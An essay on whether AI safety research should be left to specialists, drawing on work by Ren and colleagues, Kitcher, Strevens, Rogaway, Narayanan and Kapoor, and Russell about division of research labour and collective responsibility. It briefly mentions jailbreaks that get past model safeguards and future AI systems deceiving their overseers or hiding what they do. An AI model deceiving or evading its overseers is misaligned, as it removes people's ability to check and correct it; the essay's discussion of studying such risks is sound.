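# Should AI safety be left to specialists? Division of labour and collective responsibility in AI research

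## What it means to leave safety to specialists

AI safety research is aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems. Most AI researchers work on making systems more capable or cheaper, and leave safety to a smaller group of colleagues who specialise in it. People disagree about whether this is an acceptable way to run the field.

In a typical case, a researcher at an AI company works on the efficiency of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and finds a way to train a model of the same quality for half the computing cost. She does no safety research and has no training in it. When a friend asks whether that bothers her, she answers that the company has a capable safety team. Nothing here looks like misconduct, but her result will probably make AI systems more powerful, because a company that can train at half the cost can also train a larger model for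 the old price. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared language models that had not yet been trained as chatbots and found a rank correlation of 96.5% between the computation used to train a model and its score for general ability (100% would mean that the two rankings matched exactly).

### What counts as safety research

The researcher's own work is clearly capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a strategy statement from the company that makes Claude, defines the term in nearly the same way and lists efficiency work as an example. Many other projects are harder to classify.

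The standard hard case on the safety side is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. RLHF can make a model more honest and less harmful, but it also makes a model that people will pay for. Anthropic reported that safety researchers often debated whether developing RLHF "really" was safety research. Anthropic, which sells models and so had a stake in the answer, took the view that it was, because later methods for training harmless models built on RLHF and models trained in such ways can help with safety work. Ren and colleagues, who record arguments on both sides, include the objection that people like clever answers, so a good part of what a model learns from their preferences may simply be competence.

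People can also mistake an ordinary improvement in capabilities for progress on safety. Ren and colleagues gave 26 chat models a general ability score based on twelve standard tests of reasoning and knowledge, then checked how closely various safety tests correlated with it. MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations used to judge how well a model's answers match human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7% with general ability, compared with an average of 67.5% between two tests of general ability. This comparison makes the finding look a little stronger than it is, since a test will usually agree better with a combined score than with another single test. MT-Bench also measures which answers people like rather than harm. Still, a company could raise its MT-Bench score by training a bigger model and announce the gain as better alignment, which usually means getting a system to act on the goals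 or values of the people it serves. Other safety tests gave quite different results. More capable models tended to do worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

Safety research is hard to delimit partly because some people define it by its aim and others by its effect. Ren and colleagues want the label to cover only research goals that the data can separate from general improvement. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) go by what a project is for. The aim is the more useful test for deciding who does which job, because a researcher can be asked what she is trying to do years before anyone knows whether it worked. By that test, however, a project may count as safety research and make nothing safer. The label is also easy to obtain. Ren and colleagues observe that work by well-known safety researchers often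 gets it by default, and that applicants have reason to write it into grant proposals.

A larger disagreement is about which harms count. Under what Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the Safety Conception, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms of any kind from the development and deployment of AI systems. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field is only or mainly about catastrophic harms from future systems. A study of whether a hiring tool marks down applications from women is safety research under the first conception but not the second. A study of whether a future system might deceive the people overseeing it is safety research under both.

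Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that researchers often give the broad definition when they have to state one but work with the narrow one. Usage also varies elsewhere. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) restricts "existential safety" to risks on the moral scale of human extinction or worse. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) points out that the *International AI Safety Report* extends safety to cover deliberate misuse. The blog post *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* describes a researcher who said he just did alignment and "not that crazy safety stuff"; its author remarks that five years earlier the researcher might have said the opposite.

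One argument for the broad conception is that different harms can share a cause. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from, and a definition that puts these in different fields hides the connection. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that a field will prevent more harm if it ranks projects purely by how much harm they prevent than if it rules some out in advance. Someone worried about extinction may object that catastrophic risks would then get less attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first wherever it had the most merit. That is fair, but it assumes that funders and companies can compare merits across very different harms, which is hard when one of the harms has never happened. The broad conception mostly excludes research on whether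 an AI system's power over people is legitimate, or on how to do justice to those it has already injured, because such research has aims other than preventing harm.

The efficiency researcher's answer means different things under the two conceptions. If her company's safety team studies only catastrophic misuse, "my colleagues do safety" is true in the narrow sense, but nobody may be working on bias or privacy. The number of safety researchers also depends on the definition. She should not assume that researchers in AI ethics and catastrophic risk each cover what the other group leaves out. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found only fragile links between the two groups in a network of more than 6,000 papers.

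### How safety became a specialty

Twenty years ago the same researcher would have had few colleagues to point to. Burden and colleagues, in their history of the narrow, existential strand, describe work before 2000 as almost all speculation and focus mainly on two people in the decade that followed. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, initially to build a safe advanced AI itself. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and turned to the problem of safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Neural networks began to work at scale from 2012, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the concern to a much wider audience. Burden and colleagues credit these two developments together with drawing in researchers and money.

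The specialty attracted money quickly. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit in Boston, published an open letter calling for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". The signatories included the founders of DeepMind and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, and Elon Musk pledged $10 million. The institute's announcement of the first grants, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, lists 37 teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants, that would share about $7 million. Open Philanthropy, which became one of the specialty's early funders, contributed $1,186,000. The winning projects do not fit the narrow definition, since they included work on aligning superintelligent systems with human values, on AI's economic effects and on human control of weapons. Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, compared advanced AI to a rocket, where the first challenge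 is acceleration and steering matters once the rocket is moving. His comparison describes two jobs but leaves open whether the same people should do both.

Publications rose at the same time as funding, perhaps because of it. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three databases of academic literature and found a significant increase in research since 2015, with interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, contributing most. They counted ethics, policy and fairness as safety, so they measured growth in the broad field. Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, still called AI safety "nascent". It had dedicated laboratories, philanthropic backing and regular workshops at the main machine-learning conferences, but no conference of its own.

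People entered AI safety by routes that other AI researchers might never come across. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes how a community concerned with existential risk used career advising, web forums, forecasting and prize competitions to recruit members and hold together. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a separate intellectual ecosystem that is free of academia's baggage but may lack some of its strengths. Juric and colleagues had already noticed that much interesting work never reached peer-reviewed outlets and appeared instead in preprints, blogs and blog comments. A machine-learning researcher who read only journals would have missed much of this work, and so known less about what she was leaving to others.

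The arrangement is now well established. Anthropic lists separate teams for alignment, interpretability, societal impacts and stress-testing its most advanced models, and its *Alignment Science Blog* has advertised a safety research fellowship for 2026. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as institutes in Britain, Canada and elsewhere began to pay for the work. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, since both exist to reduce harm.

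### Three questions and three positions

Arguments about the efficiency researcher tend to conflate three questions: what she owes as an individual, what the field owes as a group, and how many people should do safety research.

Suppose, for illustration, that a field of 1,000 researchers needs 100 people working on safety and has 20. Nothing determines which 80 of the other 980 ought to move, and each of them can truthfully say that someone else could do the work as well or better. The field is still 80 people short. This does not show that all 980 have done wrong, or that the shortfall is nobody's problem. Filling every post would still leave open whether an efficiency researcher has to help when the safety team asks for access to her model, and whether the field has to act on what the team finds. The number of safety researchers needed also depends partly on how much one more would add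 (the marginal value of safety research), which is a factual question that moral argument cannot answer.

There are roughly three positions on this dispute. The first is that leaving safety to specialists is an ordinary division of labour. Someone talented at efficiency research may do more good there than as a mediocre safety researcher. On this view, she owes the field honest work, and safety research is the job of people who trained for it.

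Another view is that the field is collectively responsible for what its systems do, whether or not any single member is at fault. Researchers cannot meet this responsibility by pointing to colleagues, although sharing it does not have to mean doing safety research themselves.

On a third view, specialisation is acceptable as long as the amount or share of safety work stays above some threshold. The efficiency researcher's answer is then a good one, but she and others like her have reason to reconsider if safety work falls below that level.

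These views conflict less than they appear to, because each starts from a different one of the three questions. Someone could hold that the efficiency researcher has broken no duty, that her field is collectively responsible for neglecting safety, and that the neglect begins at some particular number of people.

### Safety research and the safety of one's own work

A person can defend leaving safety research to others and still object to researchers ignoring the safety of their own work. Suppose the cheaper training method makes the model less likely to refuse to help with weapons. The researcher can run a standard set of refusal tests before she hands the method over, and tell the safety team if the results look bad. She can do this without becoming a safety researcher. If she never checks, the existence of a safety team is a poor excuse, because the team may not know there is anything to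 look for.

Safety also involves decisions about publication and release. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish its capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress in capabilities. It also wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. A company that keeps building more capable models can still make such choices about them, and outsiders can ask whether it chose well.

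Safety specialists have the same obligation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats testing models for dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge of biological weapons, as part of safety research, and warns that methods for drawing out more of those capabilities could be sensitive to share. According to Juric and colleagues, MIRI decided for security reasons not to publish most of its work.

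The distinction is harder to maintain when checking one's own work takes a specialist's skill. The efficiency researcher can run a refusal test that somebody else designed, but she probably cannot tell whether her method has made a model better at hiding what it is doing. For that she needs a colleague who has the skill and the time to check.

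## The case for leaving safety to specialists

People who want to leave safety to specialists can agree that the efficiency researcher should run the refusal test, but they deny that she or most of her colleagues should also take up safety research. The simplest reason is that somebody else could do it while giving up less valuable work, even if she were better at it.

### Comparative advantage and the cost of switching

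Suppose the efficiency researcher could produce six useful efficiency results or three useful safety results in a year. A colleague on the safety team could produce one efficiency result or two safety results. She is better at both jobs. But she gives up two efficiency results for each safety result, while he gives up only half of one, so he has what economists call a comparative advantage in safety. If each splits the year evenly between the two jobs, together they produce 3.5 efficiency results and 2.5 safety results. If he does safety all year and she helps him for two months, they still produce 2.5 safety results, but efficiency results rise from 3.5 to five.

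This arithmetic shows who should do the safety work, but not how much of it the two of them should do. It also counts every efficiency result as a benefit. If each one makes models more powerful and so gives the safety team more to do, her five results are worth less than they seem. Someone who thinks capabilities research does more harm than good won't see her speed at it as an advantage.

The example also leaves out how hard it is to change jobs. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, criticises philosophers for treating scientists as if they could move effortlessly from one method to another. Changing theories may take little effort, but learning a new kind of experiment can take from a few weeks to several months. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, whom Viola cites, adds that some skills may not transfer at all. If a field moved half its members to safety, many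 of them would need retraining, and its present safety specialists would probably spend much of their time teaching.

But several months is a small part of a career, and the efficiency researcher already knows how to train and measure language models. The time it takes to switch is a better reason for established researchers to stay in their areas than for the whole field to keep its current division of labour. Viola concludes that a community should settle its division of labour mainly when it trains and hires people. He also warns that early choices tend to perpetuate themselves, since a professor committed to one school is unlikely to appoint a candidate from a rival one. If AI departments train and hire almost nobody for safety, there will be few specialists to do the work.

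### Choosing one's own problems

A researcher who does safety work only because her field expects it can pick the project closest to her earlier work and call it safety. Ren and colleagues observed that the label is easy to get, and a reluctant recruit has little reason to ask whether the work makes anything safer. Someone who chose the subject is more likely to ask, and to stay with a problem through years of poor results.

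People who choose the same subject may also share assumptions, so the specialists could all miss the same thing. Transformer's complaint about the insularity of AI safety is partly about this. A field could respond by recruiting volunteers from more places, without asking everybody to take part.

Freedom of inquiry is another reason not to press people into safety research. In *Save the World on Your Own Time*, the literary theorist Stanley Fish tells academics to "do your job; don't try to do someone else's job". He thinks academics should interpret the world and leave changing it to other people, or do it in their own time. Fish also tells them not to let anyone else do their job, which would presumably allow safety specialists to turn away unwanted help.

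Rogaway (2015) quotes Fish's advice in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* and rejects it. He writes that the advice may be harmless in literary theory, because nobody particularly expects literary theory to change the world, but that scientists and engineers do change it, and he calls refusing to direct that change "morally bankrupt". This is a good reply to Fish's own reason, because the efficiency researcher's job is to build something her employer will use, so she can hardly claim that she only interprets.

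A better argument for freedom of inquiry, which does not depend on research being harmless, is that nobody knows in advance which lines of work will matter. Even Rogaway grants that it can be impossible to foresee whether a line of work will serve good or bad ends. A field that told its members what to study would be relying on forecasts it cannot make, and it might lose an occasional project that would later have proved useful for safety. This argument justifies a researcher's freedom to choose a problem, but not to ignore evidence about it. It applies less to people in companies, whose employers already decide much of what they study.

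### Leaving prevention to those who deploy and regulate AI

Much of the work of preventing harm may belong to people who do no AI research at all. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving up passwords. A language model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or fraud. They had made the point more bluntly in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), arguing that a phishing email is an ordinary email and that the malicious part is the web page or attachment it leads to. A model could refuse to help with phishing only by refusing to write emails. Email filters, browsers that block dangerous sites and staff training work better, and they work no matter who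 wrote the message.

Narayanan and Kapoor extend this reasoning to other harms. They would address the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons mainly by controlling the purchase of materials. Catastrophic misalignment occurs when an advanced system acts against the intentions of its developer or user, with disastrous results. Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk speculative and place the main defence against it downstream as well. They think regulators are broadly right to focus on how people use AI rather than how companies develop it, with exceptions such as transparency requirements.

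Narayanan and Kapoor assign primary responsibility for accidents to "deployers and developers", and expect market forces to provide much of the incentive. They cite self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and became the leader, while Cruise was more aggressive, had worse safety outcomes and lost its licence. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. This is a small sample, and Narayanan and Kapoor also give a counterexample. Social media companies arguably neglected safety without suffering in the market, because social harms, unlike most car crashes, are hard to trace to a particular product. A defender of specialisation therefore has to ask which of these industries a given use of AI will resemble.

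If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the efficiency researcher is badly placed to prevent most misuse, and a bank's security staff are better placed. But her answer to her friend also becomes weaker, because a safety team that tests only the model cannot know what criminals will do with the model's output. She would have to say that her company, its customers and the regulators were all dealing with misuse.

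In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan favour investing in resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, over restricting what AI companies may release. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions would gain little time. They also call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming and list schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems that lack adequate defences. This is a serious problem for anyone who proposes to leave safety to people downstream of AI developers, since many of those people have not yet put adequate defences in place.

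Two replies dispute the argument itself. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor had written about context, but objects that their conclusion is too broad, because some safeguards belong in the model and deciding which ones takes skill. Narayanan and Kapoor had allowed for exceptions, such as training models to refuse requests for child sexual abuse material. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their expectation that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. The speed of adoption matters most for accidents, because slow adoption gives deployers and regulators time to learn. It matters less for misuse because, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything.

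Downstream defences also leave a gap before deployment. If a system does damage while its developer is still training or testing it, there is no deployer to hold responsible. Well-defended hospitals and power grids would still be harder to damage, but only people at the company could have stopped the test. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that developers should morally bear some of the costs that harmful uses impose on society, and that the law had no tool to make them do so.

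### Why a community gains by splitting up

Philosophers of science have studied the more general question of how researchers should divide themselves among projects when nobody is in charge. Philip Kitcher gave an influential answer in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). In his example, as Viola recounts it, a community of chemists wants to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that a chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so every rational chemist uses them, nobody tries the toy models, and the structure remains unknown.

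Kitcher then imagines a ruler who can assign chemists to methods. The chance that a method succeeds rises with the number of people using it, but levels off as the method gets crowded. If there are N chemists and n of them use X-rays, the ruler should choose n so as to maximise

p₁(n) + p₂(N − n) − Prob(both methods succeed)

where p₁ is the chance that X-rays give the answer and p₂ the chance that toy models do. The last term stops the ruler from counting the same discovery twice. In a small community, the best choice may be to put everyone on X-rays. In a larger one, the next chemist eventually adds more by joining the worse method, and Kitcher thinks we may then be grateful to "the stubborn minority who continue to advocate problematic ideas".

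Capabilities and safety are separate goals, so the research community wants to achieve both. Suppose it has 100 researchers and two equally valuable projects, one on capabilities and one on safety. If a project with n people has a 1 − exp(−n/20) chance of success, the first person to join adds 4.9 percentage points to that chance, and the hundredth adds about 0.03.

| Researchers on capabilities | Researchers on safety | Chance that capabilities project succeeds | Chance that safety project succeeds | Expected number of successes |
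|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 99% | 0% | 0.99 |
| 80 | 20 | 98% | 63% | 1.61 |
| 50 | 50 | 92% | 92% | 1.84 |

Moving the first 20 people to safety lowers the capabilities project's chance of succeeding by about one percentage point and gives the safety project a 63% chance. Moving 30 more lowers the capabilities project's chance by another six points and raises the safety project's by 29. An even split is best here because the two projects are equally valuable and difficult.

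Splitting up helps in this example only because there are two goals. If the projects were routes to the same answer with independent chances of success, every split would give the same 99.3% chance of at least one success. Kitcher's chemists split up for a different reason, because a method may be unable to give the answer however many people use it. Suppose the chance of success levels off as before, but can never exceed 80% for X-rays or 50% for toy models. If all 100 chemists used X-rays, they would have a 79% chance of finding the structure, compared with 86% if 35 of them used toy models instead.

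Both reasons apply to AI safety. AI researchers want safe systems as well as capable ones, and nobody can be sure that the most popular method in safety research will work. So the models support having safety specialists, and having specialists who disagree with one another.

### Credit as a way of dividing the work

No central authority assigns AI researchers to projects, and Kitcher also asked what would lead researchers to divide themselves sensibly without one. Chemists who care only about using the method most likely to give the right answer will all choose X-rays. Chemists who want credit for the discovery behave differently, because they also have to consider how many others are competing for it. Kitcher compares this to buying a ticket in a lottery where a player's chance of winning is the chance that the lottery pays out at all, divided by the number of tickets.

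In the two-project example, suppose that each project offers the same prize and that everyone working on it has an equal chance of winning. With all 100 people on capabilities, each has about a 1% chance. The first person to move to the empty safety project would have a 4.9% chance. More people follow until the groups are equal, at which point everyone has a 1.8% chance and would lower it by moving. This even split would happen even if nobody cared about safety, as long as safety work earned as much credit as capabilities work.

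Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, took this further by asking which system of rewards best divides researchers between projects. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, describe two schemes that Strevens compared. Under the first, Marge, a researcher's expected reward is the amount she adds to her project's chance of success, multiplied by the total reward on offer. In the example above, the hundredth person on capabilities could expect about 0.03% of the reward, compared with 4.9% for being the first on safety. Under the second, Priority, whoever succeeds first takes the whole reward, which is roughly how scientists treat discoveries.

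Both schemes encourage researchers to spread out. Priority sends more of them to the project with the higher maximum chance of success, and Strevens argues that this comes closer to the best allocation. His argument applies where any success after the first brings society little extra benefit, as when two teams are looking for the same structure. A cheaper way to train models does not make a safety result redundant, so his argument fits a race between two methods of detecting deception in a model better than the choice between capabilities and safety.

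### Where the models break down

Kitcher and Strevens assume that researchers know how many people are working on each project and how likely each project is to succeed with any given number. Muldoon and Weisberg tested what happens without this knowledge. They scattered 500 simulated researchers over a surface on which distance represented how easily two people could learn of each other's work. The researchers chose between two projects with the same total reward and the same maximum chance of success, but one project needed more people to reach that maximum. Every researcher counted the colleagues she could see on each project and joined the one where she expected the larger reward under Marge.

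The researchers divided themselves well between the two projects when they could all see one another, at a radius of about 24 units. At a radius of 12 or less, most chose the easier project, although there were enough people for a majority to work on the harder one. Below 7, nobody worked on the harder project. At a small radius, each researcher sees only a few of the colleagues on the easier project and so overestimates how much she would add to it.

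Mistaken beliefs about difficulty caused less misallocation. When Muldoon and Weisberg let the simulated researchers disagree about how hard each project was, between 1% and 7% of them ended up on the wrong project, rising to about 12% when the two projects differed more. With 500 researchers, too many always ended up on the easier project, but with 50, too many ended up on the harder one, so the results do not support a general rule that hard problems get too few people.

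AI researchers probably see less of their field than the models require, because much safety research appears outside journals. If safety is the harder project, Muldoon and Weisberg's simulation gives some reason to expect that too few people will choose it, but this is a guess because they did not model AI research.

Real researchers also have less freedom to choose their work than the simulated ones did. Viola stresses that funding agencies can steer people towards neglected methods, and that scientists in private companies often have to work on a particular project. An AI company can count its safety researchers and hire more, whatever its staff would have chosen. This control could correct the kind of mistake that Muldoon and Weisberg found, or make it worse if the company has reasons to prefer capabilities research.

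Strevens himself later qualified the optimistic picture. In a 2013 paper that Viola discusses, he observed that real scientists often herd into mainstream projects. A project's success may take years to measure. Until then, researchers depend on the opinion of their peers, and an unpopular project may lose its funding before it produces results. Safety research on future systems seems especially vulnerable to this, because those systems do not yet exist.

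A community that divides its researchers well among new projects can still neglect to check old results. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, points out that Strevens's case for Priority holds only if the winner's result is true. Journals award credit when they publish a finding, and their reviewers do not repeat the experiment first. When researchers in one large project repeated published psychology studies, only about 39% of the findings held up. Scientists at the drug company Amgen tried to reproduce 53 landmark cancer papers and succeeded with 11%, yet other scientists had cited the papers that failed about as often as those that succeeded.

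A researcher who repeats somebody else's experiment has little to gain. If it works, she has found nothing new, and if it fails, the result is often inconclusive and hard to publish. When three laboratories failed to reproduce a famous study that seemed to show people could sense the future, the journal that had published the original rejected their paper because it did not accept direct replications. Romero reports that direct replications make up less than 1% of published findings in the social sciences.

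Romero's evidence comes from psychology, medicine and the social sciences, and AI experiments may be easier to repeat where the model and code are available. But the incentive he describes matters just as much in safety research. A company that relies on a published method for detecting deception needs to know whether it works on the company's own models, but checking this will earn a researcher less credit than inventing the method did. Even a large group of specialists may leave this work undone if they compete for credit.

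The models still support dividing the work, because they assume that the hundredth person on a project usually adds less than the first, which is hard to deny. But they do not support any particular division, because the best one depends on how many people each project needs. In the two-project example, the best allocation would put 38 of the 100 people on safety if the safety project needed half as many people to reach a given chance of success, and about 59 if it needed three times as many. Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that researchers could agree on such figures even for projects in their own field.

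## The case that the whole field is responsible

In Kitcher's and Strevens's models, a community can neglect a project even when each member chooses sensibly. Rogaway believes that his field, cryptography, neglected privacy in much this way, and that cryptographers as a group are responsible for that neglect. He made this case to colleagues in a December 2015 lecture. His accompanying essay, *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, is probably the fullest argument for collective responsibility by anyone in a computing field.

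### Why Rogaway calls mass surveillance a failure of cryptography

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents that revealed how much of the world's electronic communication the agency and its partners were collecting. Rogaway concluded that cryptography had failed at its central task, though most cryptographers seemed to feel that the leaks had nothing to do with them. The field's most basic aim is to let people communicate securely, and ordinary people had almost no privacy when they communicated electronically.

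A field can also fail because a task is too hard, which would not be a moral failure, so Rogaway has to show that cryptographers had hardly tried. His main example is secure messaging, which hides who is talking to whom as well as what they say. David Chaum proposed a way to do this in 1981. At about the same time, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published a paper that showed how to define security precisely and prove that a system had it. By October 2015, Chaum's paper had 4,481 citations and Goldwasser and Micali's had 3,818. But when Rogaway looked up the ten most cited papers that built on each, the two lists had no conference or journal in common. The work that followed Chaum had mostly appeared outside the main cryptography conferences.

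Rogaway rejects the explanation that Chaum's problem was too informal for mathematicians, because researchers eventually gave it an exact treatment, though the first definition took more than 20 years to appear. Two lists of ten papers cannot show why the field split, but they suggest that cryptographers could have worked on the problem much earlier.

Money may be part of the explanation. Rogaway looked at papers from CRYPTO, a leading conference, that acknowledged outside funding from the United States. Fewer than 15% of those from 2000 to 2010 named the Department of Defense, compared with 65% of those from 2012 to 2015. He thinks that funders change what people study, and that military funders may not want progress against surveillance. An NSA employee who attended a cryptography conference in 1992 wrote afterwards that things could hardly have been better "for our purposes".

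Rogaway also thinks that most academic cryptography helps neither commerce nor privacy, and he calls it "crypto-for-crypto". By contrast, the AI efficiency researcher's work is plainly useful to her company, and the complaint against her field is that it produces powerful systems faster than it learns to make them safe.

### Three grounds for responsibility

Rogaway argues that scientists and engineers have obligations to society for three reasons: their work transforms society, the change can be for better or worse, and the work is so specialised that they have something essential to contribute to public debate. He says they have a duty to choose work that promotes the social good, or at least to avoid work that harms people or the environment.

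The first two reasons apply just as well to investors and government ministers. Only the third is specific to researchers, and it is a stronger argument for a duty to explain their work than for a duty to change it. The efficiency researcher could tell legislators what cheaper training will make possible and still do no safety research. Rogaway adds that society subsidises academic work, but this doesn't apply to people at AI companies whose salaries come from private investment.

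He also holds that people have duties because of the professions they belong to. Few of the physicists who campaigned for nuclear disarmament had built the bomb. Similarly, it was other computer scientists who turned the internet into an instrument of surveillance, but cryptographers had some capacity to help counter it.

This argument combines two reasons for holding somebody responsible: having contributed to a problem, and being able to reduce it. Both apply to the efficiency researcher, since her method makes models more powerful and she knows how companies train them. They apply much less to someone who trains a small model to recognise birdsong. The only reason to hold him equally responsible is that people call both of them AI researchers, which seems weak.

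### What Rogaway asks of his colleagues

Rogaway tells cryptographers to attend to the social value of their problems and to do research that counters surveillance, but he does not demand that everybody change topic. At the end of the essay, he says that he does not mean to criticise any individual, and that people "should and will work on what they think to be most valuable". He sees a failure when the community as a whole systematically devalues social worth, and that failure "falls on no one in particular, and yet it falls on everyone".

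Cryptographers could meet most of his other requests without leaving their own area. He asks them to think twice about military funding, learn to use privacy software, find out how products use their work, and spend an occasional evening at conferences improving Wikipedia's articles on cryptography. He would also like them to publish fewer papers and think harder about why they chose their problems. Many people he had talked to seemed to have chosen theirs only because they could do the work and get it published.

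Rogaway expects cryptography alone to be ineffective against intelligence agencies, which can infiltrate companies and influence technical standards. In his view, a field can still be responsible for doing its part of something it cannot finish by itself. The same would apply to AI researchers if, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, much of the protection against misuse has to come from banks and hospitals.

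### What critics replied

A computer science blog post, *On Phillip Rogaway's The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2016), mostly agrees with Rogaway but asks whether he blamed the right people. It suggests that computer security may have failed rather than cryptography, or that cryptographers may have done good research that nobody used. If so, more privacy research might have made little difference. A commenter replied that there was very little to use, because academics had concentrated on puzzles while telling funders and the media that they were solving urgent security problems.

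If this is true, it strengthens the case against the field. People who raise money by promising a public benefit give outsiders a reason to hold them to the promise. The promise binds them more than their colleagues, but colleagues who share the money can't easily disown it.

In *Cryptography is not a science currently*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Carboni (2015) objected that cryptographers were already well aware of the moral implications of their work. He cited Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who had condemned the short key of an American encryption standard decades earlier. The example of two famous critics does not show that the rest of the field was aware too. But if Carboni is right, telling researchers about their responsibilities will not be enough to change what they do.

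A more sympathetic objection concerns the burden on the individual. In *Reflecting on the moral character of cryptographic work*, a cryptographer who had found the essay reassuring as a graduate student returns to it ten years later. He fears that calls for morality mainly exhaust people or put them off. Most people depend on an employer for their living, so acting on their own moral judgement can be a luxury. He thinks duties to oneself and one's family should probably come before remote duties to society, though he doesn't think this permits people to ignore society altogether. The objection is a good reason to expect less of a junior employee than of a tenured professor, but it hardly excuses anyone from doing something that takes an hour.

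### The argument applied to AI

Rogaway was writing about cryptography, not AI, and said he did not lose sleep over super-intelligent robots deciding that humans were a nuisance. But others have extended his argument to other fields. *Ethical Dimensions of Visualization Research* (2018) applies it to people who turn data into charts, and warns them against believing that they merely report objective facts.

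Luccioni and Bengio (2019) make a similar case about machine learning in *On the Morality of Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers could once test an image-recognition program on a standard set of pictures and think no further about it. Luccioni and Bengio hold that, now that hospitals and police forces use such programs, researchers have a "shared responsibility" to consider ethics when they choose what to work on and for whom. They propose that each researcher ask how people will use the technology, who will benefit or suffer, how large the social effect will be, and whether the job fits her values.

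The efficiency researcher would struggle to answer the first of these questions, because people will use her method for almost everything that language models do. The questions work better for an application, such as a hiring tool, than for a general improvement like hers. Luccioni and Bengio also acknowledge that the answers will depend on the values of the person answering.

They nevertheless think researchers should educate themselves and anticipate consequences without waiting for the law to require it. They describe a "wisdom race" between the power of technology and people's ability to use it well. Technology is ahead, so even people who mean well and obey the law could do enormous damage. Catching up would require individuals to make better decisions and societies to develop better norms and laws, so responsible researchers are only part of the solution.

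Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, argues that safety is part of doing AI research well. He has pointed out that civil engineers have no separate name for building bridges that stay up. In a 2014 essay, *Of Myths and Moonshine*, he made the same point about nuclear fusion, where containing the reaction is an intrinsic part of the research. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) traces the problem in AI to how the field usually defines success. Researchers call a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives, so they could succeed completely by building a machine whose objectives are disastrous for people. Russell wants them to build machines whose actions can be expected to achieve our objectives instead.

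If he is right, somebody who builds a powerful but unreliable system has done AI research badly, rather than doing it well and leaving the safety to others. This view is appealing because it depends only on the ordinary expectation that professionals do their jobs properly, not on any special theory of collective responsibility.

But a bridge engineer usually knows what could make a bridge fall and how to calculate whether it will. Even then, the profession can miss something. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State had allowed for steady winds far stronger than the roughly 40-mile-per-hour wind that destroyed it in 1940, but they had not understood how wind could set the deck twisting. Engineers afterwards tested models of new bridges in wind tunnels, which required specialists. A bridge designer does not have to become an expert in aerodynamics, but she should not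 build a long bridge until such an expert has checked the design.

The efficiency researcher is also more like someone who has found a cheaper way to make steel than like the bridge's designer. She should find out whether the new steel is weaker and tell the people who will use it. Under Russell's comparison, the people who decide that a finished system is ready for use have the most responsibility. The comparison doesn't show that everyone who contributes to the system must do safety research.

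### A strong claim and a weak one

People who say that safety is everyone's responsibility may mean the strong claim that every AI researcher must do safety research, or the weak claim that every AI researcher must help ensure that enough of it gets done. Rogaway's closing pages support the weak claim, and so do most of Luccioni and Bengio's proposals.

The strong claim doesn't follow from a field's need for safety research. A town needs a fire brigade, but most residents only have to pay for it, keep the hydrants clear and call when they see smoke. In the earlier example, the field was 80 safety researchers short, but the strong claim would require all 980 people outside safety to take up the work.

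A milder version would have the 980 each give a tenth of their time, which would equal 98 full-time researchers, nominally more than enough to fill the gap. But if safety research takes three months to learn, training all 980 would take 245 years of work, compared with 20 years for training 80 people who then did it full time. Few of the 980 would get very good at safety research by doing it only occasionally.

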